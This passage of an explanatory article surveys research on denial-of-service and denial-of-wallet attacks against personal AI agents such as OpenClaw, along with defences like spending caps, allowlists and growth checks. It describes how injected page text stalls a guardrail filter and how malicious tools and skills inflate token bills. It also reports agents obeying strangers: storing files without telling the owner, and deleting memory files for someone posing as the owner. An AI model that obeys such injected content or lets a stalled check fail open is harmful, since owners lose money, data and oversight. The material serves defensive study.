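OpenClaw's own safeguards would probably miss both problems. According to OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection*, the general detector, which looks for repeated patterns in recent tool calls, is off by default. A narrower guard is on, but it works only just after OpenClaw has replaced old messages with a summary to make room and retried the turn. According to the documentation shipped with the May 2026 version, this guard stops the agent after three identical calls with identical results. Two chatting bots rarely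 produce identical results, and a background program makes no tool calls at all. Explicitly setting the general detector to "false" also turns off the narrower guard, even though "false" is already the default.

People can also persuade an agent to stop responding. The agent Ash had named a researcher in a public post without his consent. He rejected each remedy it offered, demanded more, and eventually told it to leave the Discord server. Ash agreed and said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, though it often replied when someone new addressed it. It couldn't leave because only an administrator could remove it. After more than an hour, the owner told Ash that the server was Ash's, and it agreed at once to stay.

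### Ten emails and a growing memory file

In the storage test, a researcher who owned neither Doug nor Mira asked each agent to remember all its conversations with her. Each agent created a file about her and added every later exchange to it, without telling the owner. The owner watched the server's disk use rise after each interaction. The researcher then sent more than ten emails in a row, each with an attachment of about 10 MB. After the tenth, the owner confirmed that the email server was unavailable.

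Ten such attachments come to only

10 × 10 MB = 100 MB,

or half a percent of the 20 GB that each agent had. The email server presumably reached some limit of its own, such as a mailbox quota, long before the agent's disk was full. The agents hardly mattered to this part of the attack, since anyone can fill a small mailbox with attachments.

The memory files would fill the disk more slowly. If each exchange adds 2 KB of text, a stranger would need ten million exchanges to fill 20 GB. If the agent reads a memory file back into its prompt, the agent would become slow and expensive to run well before then.

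### Steinberger's objection

OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, objected to how the researchers presented their results. In a post on OpenClaw's website, he writes that they ran the agents "in sudo mode with disabled guardrails" (sudo gives a program full administrator rights), with broad command-line access and no sandbox. In his view, they wrote as if this were the default installation. He also repeats OpenClaw's rule that each agent should serve one trusted person, and says the paper later gained a short acknowledgment that the guardrails were off.

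The paper's account of the setup mostly matches his. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they went against OpenClaw's recommendations, say they removed the default limits on tools, and call the result a "homebrewed" system. But only some of the agents had sudo rights, and ordinary users' main sessions also ran outside a sandbox by default at the time. The researchers did put each agent on a separate virtual machine, which protected their own computers but not the agent's files.

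Many of the findings depend on strangers being able to write to the agent. If it answers only its owner, nobody else can ask it to relay messages, keep a file or leave the server. An allowlist of account IDs would also have stopped the researcher who took the owner's display name, opened a new private channel and got Ash to delete its memory files. The findings still matter for a company whose bot answers customers, because the bot has to accept messages from strangers.

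Even a careful owner could end up with the background programs, because they might make the same request. Sudo rights don't seem to have contributed to the problem. The evidence comes from one agent on Kimi K2.5, though, and newer models may handle such requests better. An allowlist on Discord wouldn't prevent the attack on the mailbox either, because people could still send email.

### Searching code for endless loops

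In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (July 2026) searched source code for loops that could run forever. Testing a live agent reveals a loop only if someone triggers it. Their tool, IAL-Scan, translates programs built with eight common agent frameworks into a shared format and maps which steps can lead back to earlier ones. It picks out cycles that repeatedly call a model or a tool, or that keep adding to stored text, and checks whether a fixed limit covers the whole cycle. GPT-5.5 then discards candidates that look harmless, and two of the researchers read the rest.

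The researchers searched 6,549 Python projects with a tool that found 340 possible cases of a missing limit. GPT-5.5 filtered these down to 74. The researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, and the other six had a limit that the tool had missed. Of the confirmed cases, 17 let the program retry after errors without a limit, 16 allowed unlimited tool calls, and 14 let agents talk to each other for an unlimited number of turns.

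A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, for example, called its model again whenever the model returned an empty answer, each time adding a request for real output to the conversation. It had no limit on retries, so if the model kept returning empty answers, the assistant would have kept running and the conversation would have kept growing.

The 47 projects are fewer than 1% of those searched, but the true number may be higher. The researchers reviewed loops reported by two other AI-based methods and found seven that IAL-Scan had missed. They ran those methods only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found candidates, so they don't know how many loops it missed elsewhere. The filtering also varied by run and by model. Three runs with GPT-5.5 kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops, and other models kept between 41 and 54.

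The researchers confirmed the loops by reading the code, without running them, so some may be very hard to trigger. The study doesn't cover OpenClaw, which is written in TypeScript.

Some programs limited only part of a loop. For example, if a helper agent can make at most ten model calls per run but the main program restarts it whenever it fails, the total number of calls is unlimited. Limiting the helper to three runs would cap the total at 3 × 10 = 30 calls.

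### Searching for storage that never empties

Whether an agent runs out of memory or disk space depends largely on when it deletes what it stores. *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, a USENIX Security 2026 paper by Luo, Dai and colleagues, examined this in 20 open-source agents. Agents free some memory at the end of each turn, so an attacker has to fill it with one message, perhaps by having the agent load the same huge file many times. They keep other data until the session ends, so it can build up over a long conversation, and they never delete certain files.

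One agent could download any file for tasks such as literature reviews. A 30-second time limit kept each download to about 300 MB, and each session had a maximum number of turns. But the files stayed on the disk, and a user could start another session. At that rate, 34 downloads would fill a 10 GB disk in about 17 minutes.

The researchers built a tool, AgentDoS, to find such flaws. It first searches the code for places where a user can influence how much the agent stores, with no size limit. A language model then writes ordinary-looking requests meant to reach those places. AgentDoS measures how much memory or disk space each request uses, rewrites the most promising ones, and repeats the process until the agent stops responding.

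The tool found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of the 20 agents, including seven in AutoGPT. Fifteen of the flaws have received CVE numbers. OpenClaw wasn't in the sample. The tool raised no false alarms, which makes sense because it reports a flaw only after it has made the agent hang. The test machines had only 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space unless the developers specified other minimums. A larger server would withstand a single resource-heavy request better, but files that the agent never deletes would eventually fill its disk too.

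Luo and colleagues also report that AgentDoS found 36 of the 38 known flaws, or 94.7%. This probably far overstates the share of all flaws that it found. They discovered the two missed flaws by checking 103 of the places in the code that the tool had not flagged, or about 5% of them. If the rest contained flaws at the same rate, AgentDoS would have missed around 40 in total and found only about half of all flaws. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest that many flaws remain undetected.

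The two code studies also tested for different things, so an agent that passes one kind of test may well fail the other. AgentDoS found nothing in Bisheng, a platform for building agents, but Hou and colleagues use it as their main example of a loop without a limit.

### When the safety check itself stalls

Some systems use a second model, called a filter or guardrail, to review each action before the agent takes it. To judge the action in context, the filter also reads the web pages and messages that the agent has read. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) showed that text on such a page can keep the filter busy for minutes. The text resembles the filter's own safety checklist, and the filter works through it at great length. A common detector for prompt injection rated the text as almost certainly harmless.

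In the main tests, the filter produced roughly 13 to 63 times as much reasoning as usual, depending on the model. In a system with several agents, one check took more than twelve minutes, 148 times the normal duration. When agents shared a filter, one slow check made the others wait about two minutes.

A time limit prevents such long waits, but someone has to decide whether the system then allows the unchecked action (failing open) or blocks it (failing closed). The researchers tested both options with a 30-second limit on ten shopping tasks. The agent completed five tasks without an attack. Under attack, it completed six when the system failed open and three when it failed closed.

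With only ten tasks, the difference between five and six means little. The events during the tasks are more informative. When the system failed open, ten of the checks timed out, and the agent entered payment details and placed an order in eleven steps. When it failed closed, it blocked 34 of 55 actions.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins either way, since the owner loses either availability or safety, but for a personal assistant these losses are seldom equal. An owner can restart a stopped agent, but may not be able to reverse a payment or recover a deleted folder. When a check doesn't finish, it seems best to block actions like these and ask the owner, but still let the agent look something up in the owner's calendar. The system should also discard the page that caused the delay, because otherwise its text stays in the conversation and can slow down every later check.

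A better model may not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues argue that more capable models follow the false checklist more faithfully and so take longer, but their results are mixed. In a web test, the attack made checks by GPT-4o-mini about 28 times slower, but checks by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, only about seven times slower. Several of the models they tested are now old, and the study didn't include OpenClaw. Steinberger says owners who run OpenAI's Codex inside OpenClaw get its action filter, Guardian, but no one seems to have published a test of whether this kind of text can stall it.

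### Limits on ordinary work

Each limit stops a particular kind of runaway work and leaves a gap that another has to cover.

| Limit | What it stops | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum steps per message | Endless tool calls | An outer program that restarts the task |
| Time limit per turn | Hanging tools and very long tasks | Background programs that the turn has started |
| Maximum retries | Repeated attempts after an error | Many separate requests that each fail |
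| Ignoring other bots | Bots answering each other | Automated messages from a personal account |
| Storage quota | Growing files and large downloads | An attacker who uses up the quota |
| Expiry date for jobs | Forgotten scheduled jobs | Programs started outside the scheduler |

Discord marks bot accounts, so an adapter can ignore their messages before they reach the model. An owner who wants two agents to work together can instead limit the number of exchanges. A scheduled job that takes one minute can still start every half hour for years, so a time limit on each run isn't enough. Background programs need their own end date, or the owner can run the agent's tools in a container and delete it when the task is done, which stops everything still running inside.

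AutoGPT's developers fixed its download flaw by limiting each file to 100 MB and each task's folder to 1 GB. The program now also deletes the folder when the task ends. This works well for temporary files, but Luo and colleagues note that a strict quota can stop an agent from finishing legitimate work, such as a literature review that needs many papers. Developers also find it hard to predict what the agent will need later, so they tend to keep too much.

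When several people share an agent's storage quota, it can also be hard to tell who caused an outage. An attacker can fill nearly all the space, and the next person to download a normal file will then seem to have broken the agent. Separate quotas for each sender would prevent this, and an alert at, say, 80% of the total would give the owner time to clear space before the agent stops working.

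## How can an attacker run up the owner's model bill?

A denial-of-wallet attack runs up the owner's bill, often while the agent keeps working normally. The term comes from serverless computing, in which a cloud company runs a customer's code whenever a request arrives and charges for each run. A serverless system adds capacity to handle a flood of fake requests that would overwhelm an ordinary server, and the customer gets the bill. *Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) defined the attack as forced financial exhaustion and showed how it might get around defenses against denial of service. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025), ordinary monitoring often misses these attacks because performance doesn't suffer.

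A single message to an agent can trigger dozens of model calls, so an attacker may need far fewer requests than against a serverless function, where each request usually costs very little. The attacker may not have to message the agent at all, because a web service it uses or a skill the owner has installed can also trigger the extra work.

### Why an agent pays again for old text

A model keeps nothing from earlier calls, so the agent resends the conversation each time, including old tool results. Some providers store the conversation themselves but still charge for processing it on every call.

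Suppose the first call contains P tokens of instructions, skill descriptions and history, and each call adds T tokens to the conversation, mostly tool results. The second call then contains P + T tokens, the third P + 2T, and so on. Over N calls, the agent sends the starting prompt N times, the first tool result N − 1 times, the second N − 2 times, and the last one not at all. Altogether,

total input = N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T.

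With a starting prompt of 20,000 tokens and 5,000 more per call, ten calls use

10 × 20,000 + 45 × 5,000 = 425,000 tokens,

and fifty calls use

50 × 20,000 + 1,225 × 5,000 = 7,125,000 tokens.

At an illustrative price of $3 per million input tokens, the input costs about $1.28 for ten calls and $21.38 for fifty, nearly 17 times as much for five times as many calls. The fifty-call conversation contains only 265,000 tokens, not counting repeats, so the owner pays for each one about 27 times on average.

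Every model's maximum prompt length limits this growth. When the conversation gets near that length, the agent has to shorten or summarize the history. If that happens at 200,000 tokens, no single call costs more than $0.60, but the agent can still make any number of calls at close to that price.

An attacker can increase any of the three quantities. A long skill description raises P, a padded tool result raises T, and an endless task, like those Shapira and colleagues set off, raises N. The attacker can also make the model write more. The formula leaves out this output, which costs more per token than input. *SkillBloat* (Zheng and Chen, 2026) gives OpenAI's prices for GPT-5.5 as $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Phone calls add per-minute charges.

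### What prompt caching changes

Many providers keep the processed beginning of a recent prompt for a while and charge less if the next call starts with the same text. This is called prompt caching. Suppose repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price. In the fifty-call example, the owner pays the full price for 265,000 tokens and the reduced price for the other 6,860,000:

0.265 × $3 + 6.86 × $0.30 ≈ $2.85.

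That is far less than $21.38, but the repeated part still grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. If the model accepts prompts long enough for 100 calls, the bill more than triples, to about $9.42.

The discount depends on the prompt starting with exactly the same text as an earlier one. For instance, if the agent puts the current time near the top of its instructions, everything after it counts as new. Stored text also expires, so a job that runs every half hour may cost full price each time. In one experiment in *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues ran each task twice under different spending rules. The cache supplied about 15% of the input when a rule's session came first. For one of the rules, the share rose to 43% when its session came second, presumably because the provider still had text from the first. Owners therefore can't assume they will get the discount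 on most repeated text.

### When a trusted tool returns too much

*Persistent Billable State*, from September 2026, examines an attacker who controls the results returned by an outside tool that the agent already uses. The attacker can't change the owner's request, the tool's name or description, or anything on the owner's machine, and doesn't have the owner's password for the model provider. An allowlist of approved tools wouldn't stop this attacker, because the owner has already approved the tool.

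For example, the owner asks for a report on a data breach, and the agent searches a document service. The service returns a page of plausible, heavily padded text with a notice that more matches follow on the next page. The agent requests that page and gets a similar result. Each result matches the format the agent expects, and the agent sends all of them to the model again on every later call.

Zhang and colleagues first checked that padding in one result is sent again in later calls. They gave a GPT-5.5 agent a search task and added 400 tokens of padding to the first result only. The next three calls each contained about 400 tokens more than in a normal session, though the later results were clean. When they padded every result, the excess grew from 404 to 812 to 1,214 tokens. Removing the padding before the next call eliminated the excess, and the agent still completed the task. The test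 had only eight sessions, two with unreliable token counts, but the pattern was very regular.

The main study covered 243 runs on six model families, including ordinary sessions for comparison. The researchers tried six kinds of attack. Some padded every result from the start or kept changing the padding's format. Others started with small results and enlarged them later, sent the agent back and forth between several tools, or asked the model for long written answers.

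Models differed a lot in how long they complied with the attacks. On Llama 3.3, all nine runs of the most direct attack ended within two turns. An attack that started small lasted longer on the same model and used about 17 times as much input, relative to its first call. A gradual attack can therefore succeed even when a direct one fails, so an owner can't rely on the model to stop in time.

### How a multiple of 14,293 can mean a few dollars

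In the most extreme run, total input was 14,293 times that of the first call. But the most expensive session in the study cost only $3.40 at list prices. Of the 69 attack sessions that the researchers could price, 51 cost more than ten cents, and the median was about 72 cents. No ordinary session cost more than 2.5 cents. These prices exclude caching discounts, so the real bills may have been lower.

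The multiple is so high partly because it is the total number of tokens divided by the number in the first call, which can be very short. In the fifty-call example, the total of 7,125,000 tokens is 356 times the first prompt of 20,000. If the first prompt had only 200 tokens, the total would fall to 6,135,000 and the cost to $18.41, but the multiple would be 86 times as high, at more than 30,000. OpenClaw starts with a long prompt, so the same attack on it would tend to produce a modest multiple and a higher bill.

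Ordinary sessions can also have high multiples because they resend their history. One on GPT-4o reached 209. On Llama 3.3, the median was 42 for ordinary sessions and 40 for the most direct attack, although the ordinary sessions involved a different task.

The dollar figures are also limited because several of the models are old and the researchers' records don't show how many turns each run allowed, which affects how much a session can cost. An attack that costs $3 per session is a nuisance if it happens once, but a service that the agent consults every half hour could trigger it 48 times a day, costing the owner more than $140. The study doesn't estimate how often attackers gain control of such services or explain why they would use them this way. Someone who controls a tool's results could try to steal data instead, which seems more profitable.

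### Keeping, deleting or compressing old results

An agent could save money by deleting old tool results, but it may need them later. Zhang and colleagues compared three policies on 12 tasks with two providers, Groq and Mistral: keeping every result in full, deleting all but the latest, and replacing old results with short summaries of the facts. An ordinary program wrote the summaries, so they didn't require another model call.

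For tasks in which each new result repeated the important facts, keeping all earlier results cost 36% more on Mistral and 22% more on Groq than deleting them. Compared with compressing them, it cost 30% and 21% more, respectively. These figures account for caching. Other tasks required facts that appeared only in earlier results. When the agent deleted those results, it completed two of 12 tasks with each provider. When it compressed them, it completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other, about as many as when it kept everything.

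The savings came to about a hundredth of a cent per session because each task had only three tool steps. The savings should grow quickly in longer sessions, where old results come back more often. The tasks, such as adding numbers or sorting a list, also suited automatic summaries unusually well because a program can easily pick out the facts they require. It would have more trouble deciding which sentences of an email the agent will need next week.

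### Four limits before each model call

Compression doesn't limit how many calls the agent makes, so Zhang and colleagues added four checks that the agent program runs before it sends anything more to the model. They tested strict, moderate and relaxed versions, and the table shows the moderate settings.

| What the check limits | Moderate setting |
|---|---|
| Prompt size | 20,000 tokens per call and 50,000 per session |
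| Sudden growth | 10,000 more tokens than the previous call, or an increase of more than three times the first prompt |
| Tool use | 5 rounds in a row, 3 calls per round and 15 calls in total |
| Spending | $0.10 per session |

(The second growth rule applies only to increases of more than 2,000 tokens.)

The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks, and the checks stopped all of them at every setting. Without the growth check, the other checks stopped most kinds of attack several turns later, after the agent had spent 4 to 15 times as much. Recorded attacks can't adapt, so the researchers also built sequences that grew slowly enough to avoid the growth check. The other limits caught these at a cost of about ten cents.

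In tests on live agents, the checks stopped 23 of 25 attacks, and the provider rejected the other two because the requests were too large. In a separate setup, the checks stopped all ten attacks and let all 20 ordinary four-step tasks finish.

The growth check raised false alarms in only two of 1,050 ordinary runs. A much simpler rule, which stopped any session with a prompt above 20,000 tokens, blocked all six kinds of attack with no false alarms. But it acted later, after the agent had spent about a quarter of what the full attack would have cost, compared with a twentieth for a slightly adjusted growth check.

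An owner couldn't copy these settings to an agent like the one in the worked example. That agent starts with 20,000 tokens and its second call contains 25,000, so the moderate size limit would stop it at once. In the study, the moderate limit on tool use interrupted all 60 test workflows of 8 to 12 steps. The researchers changed it to apply only when the history was also growing suspiciously. The interruptions from that limit then disappeared, and the attacks in the replay still failed.

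Zhang and colleagues also looked for such limits in public code for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. They read the full code of 95 randomly chosen repositories and found a working safeguard in 17. Only one limited spending, and none had all four kinds. But the sample consisted of tool servers and the code that connects to them, and the researchers themselves argue that the agent program should enforce these limits. The maintainers of MCP's Python toolkit closed the researchers' report of the problem for the same reason. The audit therefore shows that owners can't expect a tool to protect them, but it provides little evidence about how well agent programs do.

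### Skills that create extra work

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Feng and Wang (2026) tested a malicious OpenClaw skill disguised as a verification step. The agent used several times as many tokens with this skill as with the ordinary one it replaced.

The owner asked for the latest BBC headlines. According to the skill's instructions, the news provider required a check before releasing them. In each round of the check, the agent had to write out a list of numbers in full and pass it to a script. The script either required another round or rejected the list because of a mistake, and it returned the headlines only after the last round. Because the answer was correct, the owner could not tell from it that the agent had done extra work.

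With a list of 1,000 numbers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made two mistakes and had to start again. It then wrote a one-line program that saved the list to a file, and used that file in every later round. This cut its output from roughly 1,000 tokens per round to about 30. Nobody had told it to defend itself, and it seems to have used the file because that was an easier way to get the list right.

With a list of 2,000 numbers and more rounds, the model stopped using the skill, treating it as faulty. It then tried to find the headlines by other means, including a web search and the original skill, but still had not succeeded after more than 11 minutes. This failed attack used more tokens than either of the successful ones, so an owner who counts only completed attacks would underestimate the cost.

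Dong and colleagues tested three versions of the malicious skill on the same model and measured the total size of the conversation. They report that the skill made the conversation about six, seven and nine times as large. The lowest figure looks wrong, because the totals for the smallest attack were about 125,000 tokens with the skill and 28,000 without it, a multiple of about 4.5.

Zheng and Chen's *SkillBloat*, from August 2026, automated the design of such skills. A model rewrote each of 50 real skills in 15 ways, for example by adding quality checks or repeated file comparisons. It then refined the most expensive version over five more rounds. The attack targeted the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, each with two models. On average, the worst version of a skill used 5.4 to 10.1 times as many tokens as the original, depending on the agent and model.

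In one case, a GPT-5.5 agent had to sort the notes in a meditation diary into four categories. With the original skill, it ran three commands and the task cost $0.21. With the malicious skill, it ran 28 commands and edited files ten times, and the same task cost $5.41.

The researchers picked the most expensive of about 20 attempts for each skill, so chance probably inflated the averages somewhat. But when they reused ten of the skills unchanged on new inputs, the multiples were still 92% as high on average, so the attack doesn't depend much on luck or on one file.

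For GPT-5.5, the average multiple in cost per task was 6.0, but the total cost of the set rose by a factor of about 3.5, from $133.34 to $464.31. The tasks with the largest multiples were probably cheap to begin with, as the meditation diary was.

According to Dong and colleagues, a malicious skill's long lists would appear in a Telegram or Discord chat, but OpenClaw's terminal could show only reassuring progress messages. If a scheduled job used the skill, the owner would see nothing until the bill arrived.

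### Why the highest multiples don't compare

Two other studies put the attack in the tools that an agent connects to. For *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built tool servers that made the agent call the same tool repeatedly and write a long list each time before returning the real answer. Output grew to as much as 658 times its normal length, and the final answers mostly stayed correct. The largest increase came from Mistral Large on one of two sets of test tasks, where average output per request went from only 87 tokens to 57,255. Even at $15 per million output tokens, that much output would cost 86 cents. The tests ran in a simulator where, as Dong and colleagues point out, the agent could use only the malicious tool, so it couldn't have written a script to save work, as Gemini did in OpenClaw.

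Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, added 14 tools that sent the agent into loops, for example by requiring another round of analysis after every final check. Each call looked reasonable by itself. In a coding agent, total token use rose by 5.5 to 142.4 times, depending on the model. MiniMax-M2 had the highest multiple, going from 45,900 tokens to 6.5 million, but GLM-4.6 used more tokens, going from 334,300 to 33.8 million, a multiple of 101. At $3 per million tokens, the attacked run would cost about $20 with MiniMax-M2 and about $101 with GLM-4.6.

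Lee and colleagues also tried a method that shortens models' reasoning, but it didn't reliably help, because the cost came from the number of calls.

| Study | What the attacker controls | What the multiple measures | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Results of an approved tool | All input, relative to the first call | up to 14,293 |
| Dong and colleagues | A skill | Total size of the conversation, relative to normal | about 6 to 9 |
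| Zheng and Chen | A skill | All tokens, relative to normal | 5.4 to 10.1 on average, at most 75.9 |
| Zhou and colleagues | A tool server | Output only, relative to normal | up to 658 |
| Lee and colleagues | 14 extra tools | All tokens, relative to normal | 5.5 to 142.4 |

For an OpenClaw owner, the *Clawdrain* figures are probably the best guide, since they come from OpenClaw itself. They are also among the lowest.

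Owners who run a model on their own hardware don't pay per token, but an attacker can still use up their capacity. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for 20-token prompts that make a model write for as long as possible. They sent ten of these prompts a minute to a small model on a server with four older graphics cards. Waiting times kept growing, and after about 80 prompts the server ran out of memory and many requests failed. Limiting each answer to 1,024 tokens made almost no difference. A limit of 128 tokens kept the server stable, but it would make most assistants useless.

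### What a spending cap does

A spending cap limits the bill, but it also lets an attacker knock the agent offline by using up the budget. If an owner allows $10 a day and an attacker starts the task from the worked example, an agent without caching makes 33 calls for $9.90 and then stops answering everyone until the next day. The attacker can repeat this every day. For a personal assistant, an outage is usually better than an open-ended bill, but a business may lose more from the outage than from the extra model charges.

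A spending cap can also stop useful work. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent 24 legitimate tasks with a fixed limit of 10 cents each. The cap stopped nine of them, each after nine of its ten steps. Under a second rule, the agent could spend up to 16 cents on a task if the program around it had confirmed real progress. It then completed 22 tasks instead of 13, and the average cost rose only from 9.9 to 11.3 cents. A plain 16-cent limit might have done as well, because the test didn't separate the effect of checking progress from the effect of allowing more money.

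Zheng and Chen found a similar problem when they capped output at twice the normal amount. Malicious skills then used only 1.24 to 1.39 times as many tokens as the originals, but the agents completed 48% to 68% of their tasks, compared with 76% to 94% without an attack or a cap.

Several small spending caps are less disruptive than one large one. If each task in the worked example may cost at most $2, a normal ten-call task, which costs $1.28, can finish, while a runaway task stops after 13 calls. The attacker then needs five runaway tasks to use up the day's $10. On a public bot, the owner can also give each sender a separate allowance and reserve some of the budget for personal use. Neither measure helps against a hostile tool or skill, because the extra work happens in the owner's conversation and is charged to the owner's share.

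A cap can also take effect too late if the program adds up costs only after each call, because it can't stop a call already under way. A call with 265,000 input tokens costs about $0.80 at the example's price, and a four-core machine can run 16 OpenClaw sessions at once. If each session starts such a call just before the total reaches the cap, the owner pays almost $13 too much. The program can avoid most of this overspending by estimating each call's cost and reserving that amount before sending the call.

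Owners need caps even if nobody attacks them. Dong and colleagues mention reports from OpenClaw users whose misconfigured automatic jobs used 5.7 million tokens overnight. At $3 per million tokens, that costs about $17 for one night, or more than $500 if the jobs run unnoticed every night for a month.

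## How can a messaging platform or model provider take the bot offline?

A messaging platform or model provider can stop an agent from responding by slowing it down, suspending its account or changing the rules, even when the agent's server is working and there is money left in the budget. An attacker may provoke this, but it can also happen without one.

### How fast a bot may send

Messaging platforms limit how quickly a bot can send messages. The limits in the table come from Telegram's *Bots FAQ* (as of January 2026), Discord's *Rate Limits*, Slack's *Rate limits* and, for WhatsApp, Meta's *About the WhatsApp Business Platform* and *Throughput*. The WhatsApp figures apply to Meta's official business interface, not to a linked personal account.

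| Platform | Within one conversation | Across the whole bot |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram | 1 message a second, or 20 a minute in a group | about 30 a second for bulk messages |
| Discord | varies, and Discord reports it in its responses | 50 requests a second |
| Slack | 1 message a second per channel | a further limit for each workspace |
| WhatsApp | 1 message every 6 seconds to the same person | 80 messages a second, including incoming ones |

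Per-conversation limits mostly affect the person who uses them up. WhatsApp, for example, normally lets a bot send one person a message every 6 seconds. The bot can send up to 45 messages in a quick burst, but it must then wait as long as they would normally have taken, which is 45 × 6 = 270 seconds. If a stranger provokes such a burst, the wait blocks only that stranger's chat.

All members of a Telegram group share the bot's limit of 20 messages a minute. Telegram also limits each message to about 4,000 characters, so a long answer takes several messages. If one member makes four requests a minute and each answer takes five messages, the bot reaches the limit. It then can't reply to anyone else in the group on time, though its private chats still work.

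An attacker would find it much harder to reach the rate limits for a whole bot, because the agent sends messages too slowly. A four-core machine runs 16 OpenClaw sessions at once. If each sent a message every ten seconds, the bot would send 1.6 a second, far below what Telegram or Discord allows. The gateway's own queue would fill up long before the bot reached those limits.

WhatsApp also counts incoming messages toward the limit of 80 a second, which drops to 20 if the owner also uses the number in the WhatsApp Business app. At the lower limit, twenty accounts that each send one message a second might block the bot's replies. An allowlist wouldn't help, because Meta counts the messages before the gateway can filter them out.

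Slack delivers at most 30,000 events an hour to an app from one workspace, or about eight a second. Edits and emoji reactions count if the owner has subscribed the bot to them, so a member with a simple script could use up the allowance. Slack then sends the bot a rate-limit notice every minute. Hookdeck's *Slack webhooks* warns that this notice lacks a field that ordinary events have, which breaks code that expects it. Subscribing the bot only to the events it needs makes the limit harder to reach.

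### What happens when a bot ignores a limit

A platform usually refuses a message over the limit and tells the bot how long to wait. According to grammY's *Scaling Up IV*, Telegram can ban a bot for ignoring a limit, but not for hitting one. The guide advises programmers to send at full speed and obey any waiting time Telegram sets, because Telegram can also refuse messages for other reasons, such as a server restart.

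Discord temporarily blocks a network address that makes 10,000 invalid requests in ten minutes. Invalid requests include those with a bad token or without the necessary permission, and most of those refused for exceeding a limit. A faulty bot that resends a refused message 100 times a second is blocked in 100 seconds. To trigger this, an attacker would only have to push the bot over the limit in one channel. The block applies to the address, so any other Discord bots the owner runs from there go offline too.

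A bot can also wait too long to retry. Meta recommends waiting 1 second before the first retry of a refused WhatsApp message, then 4, 16, 64 and 256 seconds between later retries. After a burst of 20 messages, the bot has to wait about two minutes. The fourth retry comes after 85 seconds, which is too early, and the fifth comes after 341 seconds, so the recipient waits nearly six minutes for a message that could have gone out after two.

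### When the same message arrives again

According to Slack's *The Events API*, a bot has three seconds to acknowledge each event Slack sends to its webhook. If it doesn't, Slack resends the event almost immediately, again after a minute, and a last time after five minutes.

Three seconds is too short for most agent tasks. If a bot takes 20 seconds to answer a message and acknowledges it only afterward, Slack delivers the message four times, and the bot may repeat the task each time. If the owner asked it to email a client, the client could get four emails.

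Redelivery can also turn a brief slowdown into a longer one. Suppose a gateway can handle 100 tasks an hour and people send it 40 messages. If it becomes too slow to acknowledge them and treats all four copies of each message as new, it has 160 tasks to do, which slows it further. An attacker only has to cause the first delay, because Slack's retries add the rest of the load.

If a bot leaves more than 95% of deliveries unacknowledged over an hour, Slack stops sending it events. The owner gets an email and has to turn deliveries back on, so an hour-long attack could keep the bot offline all weekend. Slack exempts apps that receive fewer than 1,000 events an hour, which should cover most personal assistants but perhaps not a bot in a large company.

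WhatsApp is stricter about speed. Meta wants the gateway to acknowledge half of all deliveries within a quarter of a second, and to take longer than a second on fewer than 1%. Meta also reports what happens to each message the bot sends, and tells owners to plan for three reports per message. If the bot splits an answer into five messages, the gateway may therefore have to acknowledge 15 reports as well as the original question.

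Platforms also differ in how long they keep trying to deliver messages. By default, Slack doesn't deliver events more than two hours late, though owners can turn on hourly retries for 24 hours. Meta keeps trying for up to seven days. An agent that comes back on Thursday after a long outage could read Monday's request to cancel "tonight's" dinner and cancel the wrong booking. To avoid this, the gateway can check when the person sent each message and have the agent ask before acting on an old one.

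When a bot polls for messages, Telegram returns the same ones, up to 100 at a time, until the bot confirms them by asking for later ones. If a message crashes the bot before the bot confirms it, the bot gets that message again after every restart. In OpenClaw, a message that crashes the gateway could similarly come back from the queue on disk after each restart.

### Acknowledge first, then work

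Slack recommends acknowledging an event right away and putting it in a queue for a separate process to handle. The gateway should check the signature and save the event to disk before acknowledging it. Slack won't resend an acknowledged event, so an unsaved message is lost if the gateway crashes or drops it from a full queue.

The bot still needs to recognize duplicates, because an acknowledgment can arrive too late or get lost. Slack gives every event a unique ID, and Hookdeck advises recording the ID of each event the bot processes and skipping events whose IDs are already recorded. This works only with the platform's own IDs, not with random ones like those in OpenClaw's early Twilio code.

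The bot has to look up and record an event's ID in a single step, or two copies that arrive together can both get through. It also has to keep the record for as long as the platform might resend the event, which is a week for WhatsApp.

Even then, a crash in the middle of a task can leave it unfinished if the bot marks the event as done before starting, or lead the bot to repeat an action if it marks the event afterwards. Repeating a calendar search does no harm, but for a payment it would be safer to mark the event first and ask the owner after a crash.

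### Account bans and WhatsApp's rules on AI

A platform can also block a bot completely. The risk may be small for an agent linked to a personal WhatsApp account, but if the owner has linked their everyday number, a restriction could also cut them off from family and colleagues. An attacker might try to trigger a restriction by reporting the account or getting the bot to behave like a spammer. Using a separate number for the bot limits the damage.

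The official interface avoids that risk, but Meta decides who may use it. In October 2025, Meta banned other companies' general-purpose AI assistants. According to SCL's *European Commission opens antitrust investigation into Meta's new policy* (2025), the ban covered AI providers whose main service was the AI itself. Businesses could still use AI in a supporting role, such as customer service.

TLT, a law firm, reports that on December 24, 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to halt the ban in Italy. In March 2026, Meta readmitted rival assistants for a fee. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the fee was at first sight equivalent to the ban. On June 9, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access on the old terms within five working days.

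Meta objected that the order let OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). It had also argued that technical pressures justified the exclusion, but the Commission rejected that argument, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Slaughter and May, the law firm advising Meta, says the company appealed to the EU's General Court in August. The order remains in place until the investigation ends or June 2029.

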